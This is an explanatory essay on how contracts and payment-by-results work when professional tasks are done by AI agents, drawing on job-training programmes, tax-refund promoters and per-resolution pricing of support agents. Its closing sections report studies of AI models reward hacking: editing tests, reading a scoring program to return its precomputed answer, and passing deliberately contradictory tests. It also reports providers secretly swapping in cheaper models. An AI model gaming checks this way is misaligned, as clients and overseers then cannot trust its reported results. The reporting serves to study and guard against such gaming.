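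As in construction, some professional jobs are simple, such as a monthly close for a stable company, and others are complex, such as an investigation of suspected fraud. Cost-plus contracts are more flexible, but they require costs that the client can check. They may therefore no longer be practical for a complex project if the firm uses AI internally, unless it itemises its reviewers' hours and computing bills.

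The construction industry has also made renegotiation more orderly. A standard American building contract lets the owner, builder and architect sign a change order that sets a new price and deadline. If they can't agree, many contracts let the architect order the change and set the price based on reasonable costs. A contract for a monthly close could handle the client's purchase of a subsidiary in much the same way, with an independent accountant in the architect's role.

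### Contracts built on principles

Renegotiation can also fail because people resent it. In 2005 the computer maker Dell hired the delivery company FedEx to run its returns and repairs under a contract of more than 100 pages. *A New Approach to Contracts* (Frydlinger, Hart and Vitasek, 2019) uses the deal as an example of what goes wrong with such contracts. The contract included dozens of performance measures, and FedEx met its obligations for nearly a decade, according to *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2019). Yet by the eighth year neither company trusted the other, partly because Dell kept pressing for lower prices while asking for innovation and investment.

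Frydlinger and Hart attribute such breakdowns to what they call shading. When a party feels entitled to more than it gets, it retaliates in ways no contract can prevent, such as answering slowly or doing only what the contract requires. This reduces the other side's gain by a fraction θ of the shortfall.

Suppose the client's new subsidiary adds $50,000 to the provider's costs. The client could cut this to $10,000 by spending $20,000 to tidy up the subsidiary's records, for a joint gain of $20,000, but it has no duty to help and refuses. In standard theory, the provider would pay the client to do it. Frydlinger and Hart argue that people won't pay for something they already feel they are owed. So the $20,000 gain is lost, and if θ is 0.25, the provider also shades by a quarter of the $40,000 it expected to save, or $10,000, which brings the total loss to $30,000.

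They propose a formal relational contract, an enforceable agreement that includes principles such as loyalty and equity and requires regular meetings to apply them. They expect the principles to make each side give more weight to the other's interests, and so reduce disagreement about what is fair. In their main case, a group of hospital doctors on Vancouver Island had been fighting the local health authority over workloads. Some doctors refused to admit emergency patients, and in 2015 the authority suspended some doctors' privileges. In 2018 the parties signed a contract with six principles, one of which reads "We will value each other's interests as we value our own." When Covid-19 cut the number of patients by 60% in 2020, the doctors reduced their hours, and therefore their pay, and nobody lost a job.

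The evidence is thin. It is mostly cases in which the parties report that things went better, and Frydlinger has advised on many of these deals. Frydlinger and Hart say that a standard contract is cheaper and good enough for simple transactions. The approach could suit a client whose accounting firm uses agents, because both sides have people who can meet and who care about fairness. A client that licenses an agent on the same standard terms as thousands of others has nobody at the vendor to meet. The agent won't shade its performance out of resentment, but the vendor's managers still might.

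### Implied terms and AI agents

Much of what fills the gaps in a contract between people comes from outside it. A court can read a duty of reasonable care into an accountant's contract, professional bodies discipline their members, and careless firms get a bad reputation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) argues that AI systems lack this support, and that specifying a goal for one is therefore an incomplete-contract problem. In reinforcement learning, designers train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores what it does. They can't anticipate every situation, so the scores will sometimes differ from what people want. This is a form of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The earlier version of the paper cites a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and the system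 circled the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A person whose contract pays only for moving boxes will walk around the vase, because they know the employer would object and might charge them for the damage or fire them. Most people would also feel bad about breaking it. The contract therefore contains an implied term about vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think designers can solve this by listing human norms, since the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold medical supplies that injured patients need urgently, breaking the vase may be fine. The two researchers instead propose building systems that can predict which actions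 a community would condemn and count that against taking them.

They offer no experiment to support this conjecture. Their robot also learns from a reward function alone, whereas a current agent runs on a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including material on accounting and fraud. Such an agent may well recognise a change of bank details as a warning sign, but whether it acts on it depends on its instructions and the information it has.

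An AI agent has no licence or career to lose, so the penalties that make people respect implied terms don't affect it. But its provider may lose clients or have to pay damages, which gives the provider a reason to configure and check the agent properly. That reason is much weaker if the provider's terms exclude liability for the agent's mistakes.

A client can test whether an agent meets the implied terms the client cares about. It could take past monthly closes, plant 30 payments that a competent accountant would question, and run the agent twice, once with only the instruction to reconcile the accounts and once with an added request to report anything unusual. If the agent reports 12 of the payments on the first run and 27 on the second, it can evidently recognise most of them but doesn't treat reporting them as part of the job, and a sentence in its instructions would fix most of the problem.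 If it reports 12 both times, a longer instruction is unlikely to help, and the client needs a better agent, better data or a human reviewer. The client should also count false alarms, because an agent that questions every payment would find all 30.

### What cheaper drafting can fix

AI might make much of this less important by making detailed contracts easier to write. A model can suggest hundreds of contingencies in minutes and draft a clause for each. Some evidence suggests that drafting capacity matters. *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* studied 150,000 US federal contracts from 85 procurement offices over 11 years. When retirements suddenly left the remaining officers with more work, the offices used fewer fixed-price contracts, the risk of renegotiation rose and costs went up. If AI reduces workload, clients may be able to plan jobs more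 fully and use fixed prices more often. In the earlier example, the fixed price would become the better choice if better planning cut the chance of a surprise from 40% to 15%.

Drafting with AI removes the work of writing a clause and makes it easier to think of one, at least for events that other companies have already met. It may also help against strategic silence, because the client's AI can suggest asking about scanned invoices. But the parties still have to decide what they want in each case and agree on a price for it. Drafting also can't enable a court to verify a fact that it otherwise couldn't, or supply information that will exist only after the first year-end.

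More detail in a contract can even do harm. Tirole's *Bounded Rationality and Incomplete Contracts* (2007) argues that contracts may be too complete, partly because a party may study contingencies mainly to gain at the other's expense. If both sides use AI for this, each will spend money finding clauses that favour it without improving the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, extra detail does harm when payment depends on it. If a client uses AI to write 50 measurable targets for its monthly close and pays a bonus for each, the provider has an incentive to pursue those targets and neglect the $48,000 payment.

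## What happened when people and firms were paid by results

Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about bonuses comes from a mathematical model, so it needs checking against what providers did once their pay depended on results. Government job training has some of the best records, because public agencies have paid for it by results since the 1980s and economists have studied the data closely. It also resembles professional advice in that its benefits should last for years and it is hard to know how trainees would have fared without the course.

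### Choosing the day of measurement

Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, more than 620 local centres in the United States trained poor people for work, aiming to raise their earnings above what they would have been without the training. That difference is expensive to measure. An experiment that estimated it at 16 centres took seven years and cost more than $21 million. The Department of Labor instead gave larger budgets to centres that met targets for simpler measures, mainly the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their file.

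A centre could choose that day, within 90 days of the end of training. To get the highest score, it had to close the file at once if the trainee had a job, and otherwise wait until the trainee found one or the 90 days ran out. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that centres on average did this. Courty and Marschke's chapter in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) estimates that this timing raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

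At the end of the budget year, centres could also choose when to close files. Suppose a centre's target is 64%, it has closed 100 files so far this year, and ten people who have finished their course are still looking for work. It can close those ten files now or carry them into next year.

| Trainees with a job among the 100 | Jobless trainees' files closed now | Files carried over | Reported rate |
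|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 0 | 73% |
| 66 | 3 | 7 | 64% |
| 55 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

A centre with 80 successes can close all ten files and still meet its target, but one with 66 can close only three. A centre with 55 has already missed its target, so it closes all ten and starts the new year without them. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the data, where centres far above or far below their target closed jobless trainees' files sooner than centres near it.

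Manipulating the dates seems to have made the training worse, so the department could not have solved the problem just by raising the targets. Trainees' earnings gains were smaller at the centres that did it most. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the budget year, and people who trained in June gained less. Courty and Marschke conclude that managing the files took staff time away from training. A badly run centre might both train people poorly and manipulate its dates, which would explain the difference between centres but would not so easily explain the June results.

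Consultants' contracts often also measure results on a fixed date. If a consultant's fee depends on the value of a client's overdue invoices on 31 December, the consultant can press the client's customers to pay in the last week of the year and offer them discounts that cost the client money in January.

### When a good measure stops being one

Providers who game a measure are usually hard to catch because the client doesn't see what they do. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, propose looking for a change in how well the measure tracks the true goal. A measure may be a good guide before anyone is paid for it, but once pay depends on it, providers that find easy ways to raise their scores will use them, and a high score will be a weaker sign of good work.

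Suppose three centres place 60%, 50% and 40% of their trainees in jobs, and raise trainees' yearly earnings by $1,200, $800 and $400. Both measures rank the centres in the same order. When the department starts paying for placements, the weakest centre begins choosing when to close trainees' files to raise its reported rate. It now reports 62%, while its trainees' earnings gain falls to $300. If the other centres don't change, the correlation between placements and earnings gains falls from 1 to about −0.2, and the department gives its largest award to the centre with the smallest gain.

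Courty and Marschke applied the test to new measures that JTPA introduced in 1990 and found some evidence of such a fall. The test requires an estimate of the true goal both before and after the change. A client buying monthly closes from an AI agent's provider could get the first estimate by having senior accountants examine and mark 50 closes in depth, and could then compare their marks with the agent's automatic accuracy score. If the two agree, the client can start basing payment on the score and repeat the exercise six months later.

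This evidence suggests that clients can't rely on a measure just because it has tracked quality well in the past, though they often choose one for that reason. In *Making Government Accountable*, Courty and Marschke (2003) argue that nobody can tell how easily providers will game a measure until it affects their pay, so the client has to try it out.

### Measures gamed, revised and gamed again

The Department of Labor spent about two decades trying out performance measures. Under the programme before JTPA, centres had no deadline for closing files, and the department found that some trainees' files were still open two or three years after their last contact with a centre. It introduced the 90-day rule to stop this. In 1990 it stopped measuring results on the day a file closed and began measuring them over the following three months, partly to encourage training with lasting effects.

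Centres adapted to this as well. Courty and Marschke surveyed 13 of them by telephone, and nine of the 11 that answered the question about the new measures said they now stayed in touch with trainees or employers until the three months were over. Some paid for childcare, transport or clothing, and some urged employers to keep a trainee on. They stopped once the three months had passed. These answers came from a few managers' memories, and some of the help may have led to lasting jobs. But it is hard to see why the help would end then unless centres were giving it because of the measurement date.

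The department also dropped a measure that seems to have worked. Until 1990 it judged centres partly on their spending per trainee placed in a job. Officials came to believe that this discouraged longer courses, and companies that sold classroom training lobbied against the measure. Heckman and colleagues describe a study by Marschke in which centres then offered more classroom vocational training. This was the most expensive of the main kinds of training and raised earnings the least, so trainees' gains fell. A client should therefore check whether complaints about a measure come from providers that it puts at a disadvantage.

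In 2000 a new law, the Workforce Investment Act, moved the measurement to six months after training and added a comparison of trainees' earnings before and after. This comparison can overstate what the training achieved, because people tend to sign up when their earnings have just dipped, and earnings usually recover anyway. A consultant who takes the client's worst quarter as the baseline benefits in the same way.

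Courty and Marschke suggest measuring whether trainees are in work on a random date within a long window, so that a centre that doesn't know the date has to help them stay in work throughout. Tax authorities randomly select returns to audit for a similar reason. A client can cheaply do the same with AI agents by sampling their work on days the provider can't predict.

The department could keep revising its measures because it ran much the same programme for 20 years. A company with a two-year consulting contract has less time to do this. A client that signs one very large deal, as Indiana did when it hired IBM to run its welfare services, may be committed before it learns what is wrong with the measures, so it should at least reserve the right to change them.

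### Taking the easy cases

JTPA's main measures recorded how many trainees had jobs, so a centre could score well by enrolling people who would have found work without its help. Heckman and colleagues found only modest evidence of this cream-skimming, though critics had expected a great deal. Much of the difference between people who joined and people who didn't arose before staff had any say, for example because some people had never heard of the programme.

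The budget awards were also fairly weak incentives, and some staff had other priorities. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers preferred applicants with worse job prospects. Finally, the states in the study set lower targets for centres that enrolled harder cases. A client can similarly pay more or set a lower target for difficult cases, as long as it can identify them in advance.

Choosing easy cases wastes money only if the people chosen gain less from the service than the people turned away would have. After report cards made hospitals' results public, providers began treating patients who were less severely ill, and a study by Dranove and others, cited by Heckman and colleagues, concluded that the overall effect was harmful.

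The Netherlands tested much stronger incentives. Between 2002 and 2005, its benefits agency paid private companies to find work for 243,830 unemployed and disabled people, divided into 8,510 groups. Most contracts paid part of the fee, typically about half, as a fixed amount and the rest when a person found a job. The government gradually moved some groups to contracts that paid only for placements. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied what changed in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*.

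Companies with fully results-based contracts placed 42.9% of people in jobs, and the others placed 31.6%. But the agency had mostly used the new contracts for people who already had good job prospects. Koning and Heinrich therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in the groups that moved to the new contracts with the change in similar groups that didn't. This reduced the estimated gain from 11.3 percentage points to 2.1. A client that only compared placement rates under the two kinds of contract would have estimated the effect at about five times its actual size.

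The results differed between unemployed and disabled people. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of moving to full results pay, and a dagger marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Effect of full results pay | Unemployed people | Disabled people |
|---|---|---|
| Found a job | +2.8† | +1.2 |
| Found a job lasting 6 to 12 months | +2.3† | +3.3† |
| Found a job lasting over 12 months | +0.5 | −2.1 |
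| Sent back by the company | −0.1 | +1.4† |
| Did not start for another reason | −0.1 | +5.5† |

Among the unemployed, who were easier to place, more people found jobs, and there was no sign that companies were avoiding anyone. The extra jobs were short, which the fee rewarded. Koning and Heinrich could not tell whether these jobs led to longer ones later.

The companies sent back more of the disabled people assigned to them, and the overall placement rate for disabled people didn't clearly rise. More people also failed to start the programme for other reasons, which might include companies quietly discouraging them. Koning and Heinrich also looked for parking, which means keeping people on the books while doing little for them. Disabled people who found work found it about 19% sooner under the new contracts, more than the change in placement rates could explain. This would fit with companies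 concentrating on the easiest cases, but the study had no direct record of how much help anyone received.

Group size mattered too. In groups of fewer than 50, companies sent back more people and placements didn't rise. A company paid only for placements can lose money on a small group through bad luck alone, and it can reduce that risk by picking its cases. Luck averaged out more in the larger groups.

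Companies did little cream-skimming overall. They sent back only about 2% of people, because they knew that returning too many would hurt their chances of winning the next contract. The study compares full results pay with contracts that already paid about half by results, so it doesn't measure the effect of tying the first half to results. Judging by this study, a client that already ties half of a fee to results might get a small gain on routine work by tying more, but could do harm on difficult cases.

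An AI agent's provider can also send cases back, by setting the agent to pass difficult ones to the client's staff. If the fee depends only on the cases the agent completes, the provider loses nothing by doing this, and the staff are left with the most time-consuming work. The client should count the returned cases and compare their difficulty with that of the cases the agent kept.

### A percentage of the refund

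The Dutch companies could harm the people they were supposed to help. A professional paid by results can also harm the public. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government created the Employee Retention Credit, a tax refund for businesses that kept paying their staff. It was worth up to $5,000 per employee for 2020 and up to $7,000 per employee per quarter in 2021. To qualify, a business generally had to show that a government order had suspended its operations or that its sales had fallen sharply.

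Firms known as promoters advertised heavily and offered to file claims for a share of the refund. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, warned businesses about them. Its list of warning signs included percentage fees, promises to determine within minutes whether a business qualified, and refusals to sign the return, which left only the business exposed to risk (IRS, 2023). Some promoters claimed that every employer qualified.

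Suppose a promoter charges 25% on a $200,000 claim and spends $2,000 preparing it. The $50,000 fee makes the claim worth filing for the promoter if there is more than a 4% chance that the IRS will pay. The business keeps $150,000 if the claim is valid. If the IRS pays and later disallows the claim, the business has to return the $200,000, possibly with a 20% penalty of $40,000, and it has also paid the promoter. With the penalty, it loses $90,000 before interest, so it should want at least a 37.5% chance that the claim is valid. If the IRS never notices that a claim is invalid, taxpayers as a whole bear the loss.

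The IRS (2024) reviewed more than a million claims for the Employee Retention Credit, worth over $86 billion and filed during the aggressive marketing of 2023. Between 10% and 20% showed clear signs of being wrong, another 60% to 70% carried an unacceptable level of risk, and 10% to 20% looked low-risk. Claims in the middle group had warning signs but may not all be wrong. The review also doesn't separate the effect of percentage fees from other causes. The credit was generous, its rules were complicated, and the IRS had paid many claims quickly, so the credit would probably have attracted bad claims under any type of fee.

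Enforcement came late and recovered only part of the money. By the time of the review, businesses had disclosed $1.09 billion through a voluntary programme and withdrawn claims worth $531 million. The IRS had opened 450 criminal cases involving nearly $7 billion of claims, and 16 investigations had led to convictions. The IRS had stopped processing new claims in September 2023 but was still receiving more than 17,000 a week.

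Congress responded in 2025 by barring payment of Employee Retention Credit (ERC) claims for the second half of 2021 that businesses filed after 31 January 2024, even if they met the conditions (IRS, 2025). Some honest businesses lost refunds because others had made bad claims. Congress also extended the 20% penalty on erroneous refunds to employment taxes, according to Covington's *Reconciliation Bill Affects Pending ERC Claims, Cracks Down on ERC Promoters* (2025).

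Promoters now face a $1,000 penalty each time they fail to check a claim with due diligence. Plante Moran's *How the One Big Beautiful Bill impacts the ERC* (2025) explains that a firm charging a share of the refund counts as a promoter if it earns more than 20% of its revenue from ERC work. Any other firm counts if ERC work brings in more than half its revenue, or more than 20% and over $500,000. A large firm that earns 20% or less of its revenue from ERC work can therefore charge a percentage without counting as a promoter.

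The penalty is small compared with the fees. In the example above, even if the promoter were certain to pay it, filing would be worthwhile with a chance of payment above 6%, compared with 4% without the penalty. Kiplinger's *Are Employee Retention Credit Refunds at Risk Under Trump's Tax Agenda?* reported that the IRS had yet to define due diligence, and that it has six years to audit claims for the second half of 2021, by which time a promoter may have closed down.

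### Why lawyers may take a share and auditors may not

Rules on contingent fees, which depend on the result, vary widely by profession. A lawyer in the United States can usually take a third of an injured client's damages, but an auditor can't charge more for a clean audit opinion. The difference makes sense given who would be harmed by a wrong result and whether that person can defend themselves.

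The people who rely on an audit opinion are mostly investors and lenders, who don't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. If the auditor earned more for approving the accounts, both the auditor and the company's managers would gain from overlooking a problem, and the investors would find out too late. When a plaintiff's lawyer works for a contingent fee, the defendant has a lawyer too, and a judge or jury decides before any money changes hands. A lawyer who takes a hopeless case on these terms usually earns nothing. This protection is incomplete, because defendants still have to pay to fight weak claims. American bar rules forbid contingent fees in criminal defence and in much divorce work.

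Tax refunds fall in between. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants bars its members from charging contingent fees for preparing tax returns and most refund claims, but it allows them in some cases where the tax authority can be expected to act as an opponent and examine the claim closely. With the Employee Retention Credit, the IRS often paid claims before checking them. Many promoters weren't accountants, so the profession's rules didn't apply to them, and in 2014 a US court had struck down the IRS's own limits on contingent fees for ordinary refund claims.

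The US government pays contingent fees to Medicare's recovery auditors, private companies that look for improper payments to hospitals and doctors under the public health insurance programme for older people. The auditors have typically received around a tenth of the money they identify. They must return the fee if the finding is overturned on appeal, so they risk earning nothing from weak findings. Hospitals, however, are not compensated under this rule for the time they spend on appeals. They filed so many that in 2014 Medicare offered to settle many disputes over inpatient care by paying 68% of the disputed amount. Medicare later made the auditors wait for their fee until the second stage of appeal was over.

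Outsiders can also lose when the client's own managers accept a bad deal. Eskom, South Africa's state-owned electricity company, paid McKinsey and a local partner about 1.6 billion rand under a contract that tied their fees to savings and lacked the required Treasury approval. McKinsey returned about 1 billion rand in 2018. In 2024 its African subsidiary agreed to pay more than $122 million to resolve a US bribery investigation involving Eskom and another state company. The bribery makes the case poor evidence about results-based fees in general, but it shows that putting a consultant's whole fee at risk doesn't protect the public if nobody independent checks the deal.

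These cases suggest a rule for work done by AI agents. If the result is for the client's own use and the client can check it, the fee can depend on the result. If others will rely on the work, as with accounts, safety certificates or tax claims, the fee should depend on the result only when someone with opposing interests examines the work before the payment becomes final.

### Where paying by results worked

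Aircraft engine maintenance is one of the clearest successes of paying by results. Airlines used to pay engine makers for the labour and parts in each repair, so the maker earned more when an engine broke down. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays for the hours the engine flies, and the maker covers the cost of maintenance. In 2012 Guajardo, Cohen, Kim and Netessine compared the two types of contract using records from a major engine manufacturer. They found that engines under performance-based contracts were 25% to 40% more reliable, after adjusting for customers choosing their own contracts. The manufacturer scheduled maintenance more often for these engines and seems to have done it more carefully.

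Aircraft engines are among the easiest cases for results pay. An engine records its own flying hours, a breakdown is obvious to everyone, and the maker does the repairs. The maker also loses money when it repairs an engine badly, because the engine comes back and earns nothing in the meantime.

Fixed-price software contracts are closer to professional work. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts that a provider with a fixed price will cut quality to save money. But Gopal and Koka (2010) studied projects by an Indian company that wrote software for foreign clients and found higher quality under fixed prices than under time and materials. A developer with a fixed price had to correct defects at its own expense, so careful work raised its profit, while under time and materials the client paid for the corrections. The two results are compatible, because the model is about losses of quality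 that the client can't prove, and a client can easily prove that a program crashes. The study covers only one company, and clients tend to choose fixed prices for simpler projects, which may turn out better anyway.

Private firms also limit the damage from results pay by adding judgment. Heckman and colleagues cite a study by Gibbs and others of car dealerships, where owners chose measures of managers' work that made up for each other's weaknesses, gave less weight to measures that discouraged cooperation or encouraged short-term thinking, and added bonuses based on their own opinion of the manager's work. Such bonuses can't be verified, so they depend on trust. They would suit a professional firm that the client expects to hire again better than an AI vendor that sells on standard terms.

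### Which conditions hold for AI agents

Several conditions separate the successes from the failures.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed | Work by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider can't choose when or how the client measures | Engine flying hours | JTPA job placements | Holds if the client controls the records and picks the sample |
| The provider can't choose its cases, or the price allows for difficulty | Targets adjusted for trainees' characteristics | Disabled people in the Netherlands | Agents can attempt every case, but providers can set them to hand back the hard ones |
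| Bad luck averages out | Large Dutch groups | Small Dutch groups | Holds for frequent tasks, but not for one-off projects |
| Defects cost the provider money | Engines and fixed-price software | Employee Retention Credit | Depends on the contract |
| Somebody checks the result before payment becomes final | Lawsuits | Employee Retention Credit | Possible for reconciliations, difficult for tax and legal opinions |

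Invoice reconciliation by an AI agent can meet all of these conditions if the contract is well designed, but strategy advice meets few of them, whether a person or an agent gives it.

Fixed prices improved the software projects Gopal and Koka studied because the company had to pay programmers to repair its mistakes. But an AI agent can redo a reconciliation for a few dollars of computing, so a promise to correct errors for free gives its vendor little reason to avoid them. To have the same effect, the contract would need to make errors expensive for the vendor in another way, such as by requiring a refund of several times the task's price or charging the vendor for the hours the client's staff spent finding the mistake.

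Cheap work also makes speculative claims more attractive. If an agent cuts the cost of preparing the $200,000 claim from $2,000 to $20, a promoter with a 25% fee can expect to profit from filing it if the chance that the IRS will pay is above 0.04%. The cost of preparing a claim used to discourage at least the most hopeless ones. Making the promoter return its fee when a claim fails, as Medicare does with its auditors, wouldn't have the same effect, because the promoter would lose only the $20.

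A promoter that also had to pay the $40,000 penalty on a failed claim would need about a 44% chance of success for the claim to be worthwhile, assuming the IRS caught every invalid claim. Under the original deal, the business needed only a 37.5% chance. A client that buys tax claims, insurance appeals or legal demands from an AI agent for a percentage fee should therefore ask who pays the penalty if one is wrong, and whether that party will still have the money six years later.

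## How AI agents and their sellers can game a measure

When an AI agent does the work, its provider can still game the measure, as some job centres and tax promoters did. The client can too, and it saves money if good work appears to fall short. The AI model inside the agent doesn't receive the fee, but its training rewarded high scores, so it may raise a score without doing the work, even when this costs its provider money.

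### What counts as a resolved query

Outcome contracts for AI agents are most developed in customer support, where providers usually bill per "resolution", meaning a customer's query that the agent settles without a human. The main difficulty is that a customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

Intercom, which has renamed itself Fin after its agent, charges $0.99 for each query the agent resolves. A query counts as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or when 24 hours pass after the agent's last answer without a request for more help. The company acknowledges that it bills for a frustrated customer who leaves. It cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later month, but a customer who phones the client instead wouldn't trigger that rule. If the agent detects the frustration and passes the customer to a human,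 the client pays nothing. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom still charges when a customer asks for a person and then goes silent, if the client has turned on a setting that collects information before a handover.

Salesforce charges $2 for each conversation that it counts as successful. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, its head of product for the service agent told Martin that a successful conversation has at least two turns and that the customer's final feedback isn't explicitly negative. If the customer asked for a human, the final feedback must be explicitly positive. Silence counts as success after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a phone call. Salesforce had announced that it would not charge when a customer "walks away unhappy", but it can't keep that promise for customers who leave without a word because, as its product head told Martin, it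 can't see why somebody closed a tab. If a client disputes a bill, Salesforce supplies transcripts, which show whether it applied its rules correctly but not whether the customer's problem was solved.

Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation. If the model judges that the agent met the request, the resolution is "verified" and uses up part of the client's paid allowance. Otherwise it is "contained" and free. This definition protects the client better than the other published ones, but the checker belongs to the seller and reads only the text, so it can't detect whether a promised refund arrived.

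Sierra, which builds support agents for large companies, agrees with each client in advance on what counts as a resolved case. Its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* states that "in most cases" there is no charge if an issue is unresolved or escalated, so the client has to negotiate the exceptions and whether an issue counts as resolved when the customer stops replying.

| Seller | Who decides | Wait before silence counts | Customer who gives up silently |
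|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Fixed rules that Intercom applies | 24 hours | Billed, unless the customer returns to the same conversation |
| Salesforce | Fixed rules that Salesforce applies | 2 hours, or 10 minutes by phone | Billed, if there were at least two turns |
| Zendesk | A language model in Zendesk's system | 72 hours | Billed only if the model judges the request resolved |
| Sierra | Criteria agreed with each client | Negotiable | Depends on the criteria |

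Suppose 1,000 conversations end when the customer stops replying, and 300 of those customers gave up. Intercom bills $990 and Salesforce bills $2,000, so the client pays $1.41 or $2.86 for each query the agent solved. If Zendesk's model catches 200 of the 300 failures and wrongly rejects 35 of the 700 successes, the client pays for 765 conversations, including 100 failures.

A provider can also raise its income through the agent's design. If a customer stops replying, Intercom bills the client when the agent's last message was an answer, but not when it was a clarifying question. Intercom therefore earns more from conversations with impatient customers if its agent guesses instead of asking. In sales conversations, Intercom charges $9.99 when the agent finds that a prospect meets the client's criteria and $0.99 when it finds that they don't, so a lenient agent brings in about ten times as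 much on a doubtful case. There is no evidence that Intercom has tuned its agent this way, but a client would find it hard to tell.

Sellers also change how they define their measures. Intercom used to bill only for queries that the agent settled alone, but now bills for "outcomes", which include planned handoffs to a human. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that its automated resolution rate now includes contained cases, which Zendesk doesn't bill. A client with 400 verified and 200 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations would have seen a rate of 40% before 18 May 2026 and 60% afterwards, with no change in the service. Zendesk is also recalculating up to two years of past figures, so a bonus tied to the old rate would no longer match the dashboard.

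Even people close to these sellers get the rules wrong. Stripe, which processes Intercom's payments, wrongly states in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that Intercom charges only when a customer confirms the answer. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest), a thread on Intercom's customer forum, Intercom admits that it wrongly told an audience that a reply from the client's staff would cancel the charge. Clients may soon have fewer definitions to choose from, since Salesforce (2026) has agreed to buy Intercom for about $3.6 billion.

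### The same rule in tax, contract review and consulting

In professional work, a client may be silent because it hasn't yet found the mistake. Many service contracts have a "deemed acceptance" clause, under which work counts as accepted unless the client objects within a set period. Suppose an AI vendor charges $40 for each contract its agent reviews, and the client has ten working days to object. The agent misses a clause that renews a software licence for three years. Nobody notices until the renewal date two years later, long after the client has paid.

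In tax, a provider could define a successful filing as one the tax authority doesn't question within 90 days. The US tax authority usually has three years to demand more tax, so a careless return would nearly always pass. In consulting, a provider could count savings when it identifies them. If it identifies $5 million of savings but the client achieves only $1.5 million, a 10% fee would be $500,000 instead of $150,000.

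These versions are worse for the client than the support version. A customer whose billing problem wasn't solved often contacts the company again within days, so the client can count repeat contacts. With a tax return or a contract, the seller's window can close before any evidence of a mistake appears.

A measure that treats silence as success can also count a failure as a success when the client's staff are slow to reply. Under the rules in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which applied before May 2026, an emailed reply with suggested articles could count as a resolution if the customer clicked a link and nobody replied to the ticket for 72 hours. One client, commenting on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, checked 100 tickets and found that about 30 had not actually been resolved. The client said its own staff could take longer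 than 72 hours to reply in busy seasons. This is one client's small sample, but a legal department that takes a month to read a memo would have the same problem if its contract treated work as accepted after ten days without a reply.

### Swapping in a cheaper model

A provider that has promised a strong AI model can secretly use a cheaper one for some or all of the work. If a provider processes 100,000 documents a month at a computing cost of $0.40 each, switching entirely to a weaker model that costs $0.04 per document saves it $36,000 a month. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* describes this as a moral hazard problem, because the client sees the bill but can't see the computing used to do the work.

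Sending easy documents to a cheap model is sensible engineering, and a client with a reliable acceptance test may not care. But some clients pay for the strong model because they can't test the result well, as with a tax opinion, and the substitution harms them.

If a provider swaps a strong model for a weaker one, the client will find it hard to tell from the output, because the two models give the same answer most of the time and one model can word its answer differently on every run. Suppose the strong model gets 90% of documents right and the weak one 80%. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the weak model handled every document, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the client would need experts to grade about 70 documents. If the provider uses the weak model for only a quarter of the documents, accuracy falls to 87.5% and the client needs to have about 950 graded. At half an hour each,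 that is 475 hours of expert time. A provider that recognises the client's test documents could also send those to the strong model.

Cai and others (2025), cited in *Adaptive Contracts*, examined many ways to audit for model swaps and concluded that swaps are hard to detect from responses alone. They suggested requiring providers to release statistical data about how the model generated its answers, or using hardware that can prove which model ran.

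A model can also change without any intent to cheat. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models through their sellers' online services over three days in July 2026. It warns that those services may change, so anyone repeating the tests should use a fixed model version. A client that tests an agent before signing a two-year contract should do the same. The contracts that best deter secret model swaps depend on inspection, which belongs to the checking stage.

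### Models that learn to raise the score

Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high score more likely. The score might come from automatic tests or another model's verdict. If a coding model can pass a test either by fixing the program or by editing the test, and the scoring doesn't catch the edit, training makes both behaviours more likely. Raising the score in a way the designers didn't want is called reward hacking. The boat that circled its targets without finishing the race was an early case, and general-purpose models now reward hack too.

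In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported how often OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring on two groups of tasks. On AI research tasks, o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (30.4%). In one case it was supposed to write a faster program, but instead it found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already computed. On a broader set of software tasks, it exploited the scoring in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR suggested that the rates differed because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks but usually not in the others. This is a reason for clients to keep the details of an acceptance test where the agent can't read them.

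*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions fails, so every pass indicates cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On a set of short programming problems, an instruction to stop and report any contradiction cut GPT-5's cheating from over 90% to about 1%, but stricter wording helped much less on the tasks from software projects.

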